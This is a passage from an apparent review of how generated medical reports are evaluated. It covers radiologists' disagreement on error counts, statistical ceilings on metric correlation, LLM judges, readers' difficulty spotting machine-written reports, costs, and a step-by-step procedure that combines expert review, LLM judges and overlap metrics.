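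Reporting both versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) avoids confusing the reliability of a single rating with that of an average. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) reports one ICC for a single rating and another for the average of five.

### Where radiologists disagree

For each of the four sets of candidate reports, Li and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the error counts of every pair of ReXVal's six radiologists and averaged the results. The table gives the lowest and highest average for each type of error.

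| Type of error | Clinically significant | Insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Missing finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.31 |
| Comparison that the reference does not make | 0.12 to 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Missing comparison | 0.12 to 0.41 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

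The radiologists agreed moderately on the number of clinically significant false and missing findings. For most types of insignificant error, one radiologist's count barely predicted another's. They did not record why they considered an error significant, so nobody can check who was right when they disagreed.

Splitting errors into twelve groups makes agreement look worse than it is for a whole report. Many reports have no errors of a given type, so a single extra count by one radiologist can lower the correlation. If two radiologists find the same error but only one calls it significant, agreement drops for both significant and insignificant errors.

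Corbière and colleagues measured how much the second problem matters on CT reports. A language model rewrote the reports on 100 scans three times each and inserted up to seven errors per version that the team intended to be significant. Two radiologists then compared each version with the original without knowing which errors had been inserted. Kendall's coefficient between the radiologists was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. They judged only 29% of the 1,582 errors they recorded to be significant.

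Radiologists can disagree even about whether two reports mean the same thing. Jeong and colleagues sampled 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, and three radiologists rated each pair. All three gave the same answer for only 68.5% of the pairs, even though hardly any of the rewrites could have changed a doctor's decision. Some radiologists marked a harmless change in the level of detail as a minor discrepancy, while others saw no difference.

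Experts mostly agree on what a report says, but they agree less on what is missing or how much an error matters. In *Who labels best*, eight radiologists filled in fixed fields from CT reports on blood clots in the lungs and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.985. In *RadCLARE*, two radiologists searched 1,000 reports for errors. Their kappa was 0.77 for finding errors, and their Gwet's coefficient was 0.94 for classifying the errors both had found.

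### The highest score a metric can reach

Disagreement between experts limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Suppose each radiologist's count is the true count plus a personal error unrelated to anyone else's, and two radiologists correlate at $r$. A perfect metric would then correlate with one radiologist at $\sqrt{r}$, and with the average of $k$ radiologists at

$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

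For significant errors on ReXVal, $r$ ranges from 0.12 to 0.55. A perfect metric would have a correlation between 0.35 and 0.74 with one radiologist, and between 0.67 and 0.94 with the average of all six. At $r = 0.30$, the two limits are 0.55 and 0.85. (The formula is for Pearson's coefficient, so it is only a rough guide to Kendall's.)

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself, which helps explain why the LLM judge of the management problems agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with one another. This can also happen in medicine. RadMatch reaches 0.45 on significant errors in the CT reports, above the radiologists' 0.40, but 0.53 on all errors, below their 0.69. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), rankings from rubrics written by a language model had a median agreement with individual clinicians of 0.42 to 0.46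 in the last three experiments, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

Published figures for expert agreement can also differ for the same data. Ostmeier and colleagues report Kendall coefficients of 0.41 to 0.60 between ReXVal's experts, but Corbière and colleagues cite 0.81 from the same paper. The higher figure probably compares each radiologist with the group's average. A metric that scores 0.65 would therefore look better than the experts against the 0.41 to 0.60 range, but clearly worse against 0.81.

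Averaging several experts' scores cancels out random slips but not mistakes they share, such as all overlooking the same error. In the CT study, the radiologists recorded on average only 70% to 84% as many errors as the team had planted. They may have thought some errors too trivial to record or counted two as one, but they probably overlooked others.

Averaging expert scores does not resolve real differences of opinion. If three of six radiologists call an error significant, the average is 0.5 significant errors, a count that none of them gave.

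Whether an LLM judge passes its test can depend on the standard chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert gets easier as the experts disagree more.

### Fluent text, tired readers and cost

Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026), in *The detectability paradox*, tested whether medical readers can judge generated reports and recognise them as machine-written. A language model extracted the facts from 4,212 medical reports, half in English and half in French, into structured records, and other models wrote new reports from those records. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did best, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.70 against the original reports.

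Nine raters, four of them qualified physicians and the rest still in training, scored 100 reports for accuracy, fluency and completeness. A quarter of the reports were human-written, and the raters didn't know which. The overall average was 4.6 out of 5. In a second test, the raters guessed who had written each of 100 reports, half of them by Phi-4. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A program trained to recognise machine-written text was right 98% of the time.

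Rouhizadeh and colleagues conclude that human oversight is not a sufficient safeguard. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a doctor doesn't need to know who wrote a report to notice a wrong dose. The program with 98% accuracy recognises typical wording, so it would pass a human-written report full of errors. The scores are also weak evidence of safety, since an average of 4.6 could include a few dangerous omissions, as the team acknowledges. The raters compared the reports with the extracted records, so they could not have known if the first model had left out an allergy.

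Radiologists in the CT study did not record some errors, which is more direct evidence that fluent text can hide mistakes. A language model had rewritten the reports in a consistent professional style, and the radiologists had the originals beside them. In everyday use, a doctor checking a draft often has less time and no correct version to compare it with. Croxford and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

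Fatigue is a plausible cause of missed errors, but there is little direct evidence for it. Each clinician in the Belgian study had to answer about 2,850 questions, 95 for each of 30 summaries. One clinician agreed with the others much less than the rest did, and Deschepper and colleagues suggest that delays in starting and finishing the work contributed. They recommend giving experts protected time. They could not measure how long the work took because participants could take breaks with the program running.

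The largest part of the Belgian project's budget went on computing infrastructure and security rather than the experts' hours. Even filling in the fixed fields took the radiologists 32.8 hours for the whole set, at only 43 seconds per report.

Expert scoring is expensive, which keeps samples small. In *A two-stage workflow for vitiligo diagnosis* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three skin specialists rated 30 generated reports, and average scores ranged from 4.13 to 4.52 out of 5. Thirty reports can give a reasonable estimate of an average but reveal little about rare errors. If experts find no dangerous errors in 30 reports, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 reports without a dangerous error.

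### Combining the methods

A reasonable procedure uses experts, LLM judges and overlap metrics each for the part they do best:

1. Clinicians or forensic examiners list the harmful errors before anyone scores a text, with an example of each. In a radiology report, the list would include a wrong side and a missed pneumothorax. In a forensic report, it would include a citation that doesn't support its claim. Vague instructions cause disagreement later. In the Belgian study, the prompt asked for "temporary medication", and clinicians interpreted the phrase differently when they checked the medication section.
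2. At least two experts score the same sample without knowing who or what wrote each text. The sample should include human-written texts and some that contain known errors, so the researchers can see how many the experts miss. Repeating a few texts shows whether experts agree with themselves, which *CQA-Eval* (2025) measures for answers to clinical questions.
3. The researchers calculate agreement for each criterion and publish the full table of answers, because a single coefficient can mislead. The experts can then settle their differences by discussion, as the doctoral researchers did for disputed claims in the Android reports, but the original scores should stay on record.
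4. The researchers choose the judge's prompt and model on one set of cases and test it on another. They compare its agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with one another, and check separately how many harmful errors it catches.
5. Once the judge is in use, experts keep reading a share of the texts, including some that it passed. The researchers repeat the test after every change to the judge or the program that writes the texts.
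6. BLEU or ROUGE runs on a fixed set of cases to detect sudden changes. If the average ROUGE-L falls from 0.45 to 0.30 after an update, the program may have started cutting off its reports or may only have changed style, and an expert has to look.

Experts need to read some of the texts that the judge passed, because those include every error it missed. Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 summaries a month, 20 of them dangerous. The judge flags 16 of those and 98 of the safe ones. Experts who read only the 114 flagged summaries would never see the other four dangerous ones. If they also read a random 100 of the 886 unflagged summaries each month, they would find about five of the missed ones a year. At ten minutes each, the 214 readings would take 36 hours a month, compared with 167 hours for reading everything.

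Several published protocols cover parts of this procedure. The Wisconsin team behind PDSQI-9 carried out the first four steps most completely. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, neither the judge nor the physicians were consistently more favourable to the system.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* addresses the fifth step. It uses kappa to compare a "jury" of several language models with a physician standard, and concludes that the jury can reproduce expert fact-checking well enough to monitor clinical summaries continuously. The score measures whether the right facts are present, so a hospital would need a separate check for invented ones.

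*AI Consilium* recommends testing an LLM judge on each criterion separately. In a comparison it cites, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists check 1,091 of RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 pairs of reports. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matches between findings and 93.6% of the errors that RadMatch counted. Of the 100 errors it had called significant, they kept 75 as significant and downgraded the rest. The confirmation rates may be somewhat too high, because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own, and only one radiologist reviewed each pair. But this kind of audit shows developers what to fix, in this case RadMatch's tendency to overstate how serious an error is.
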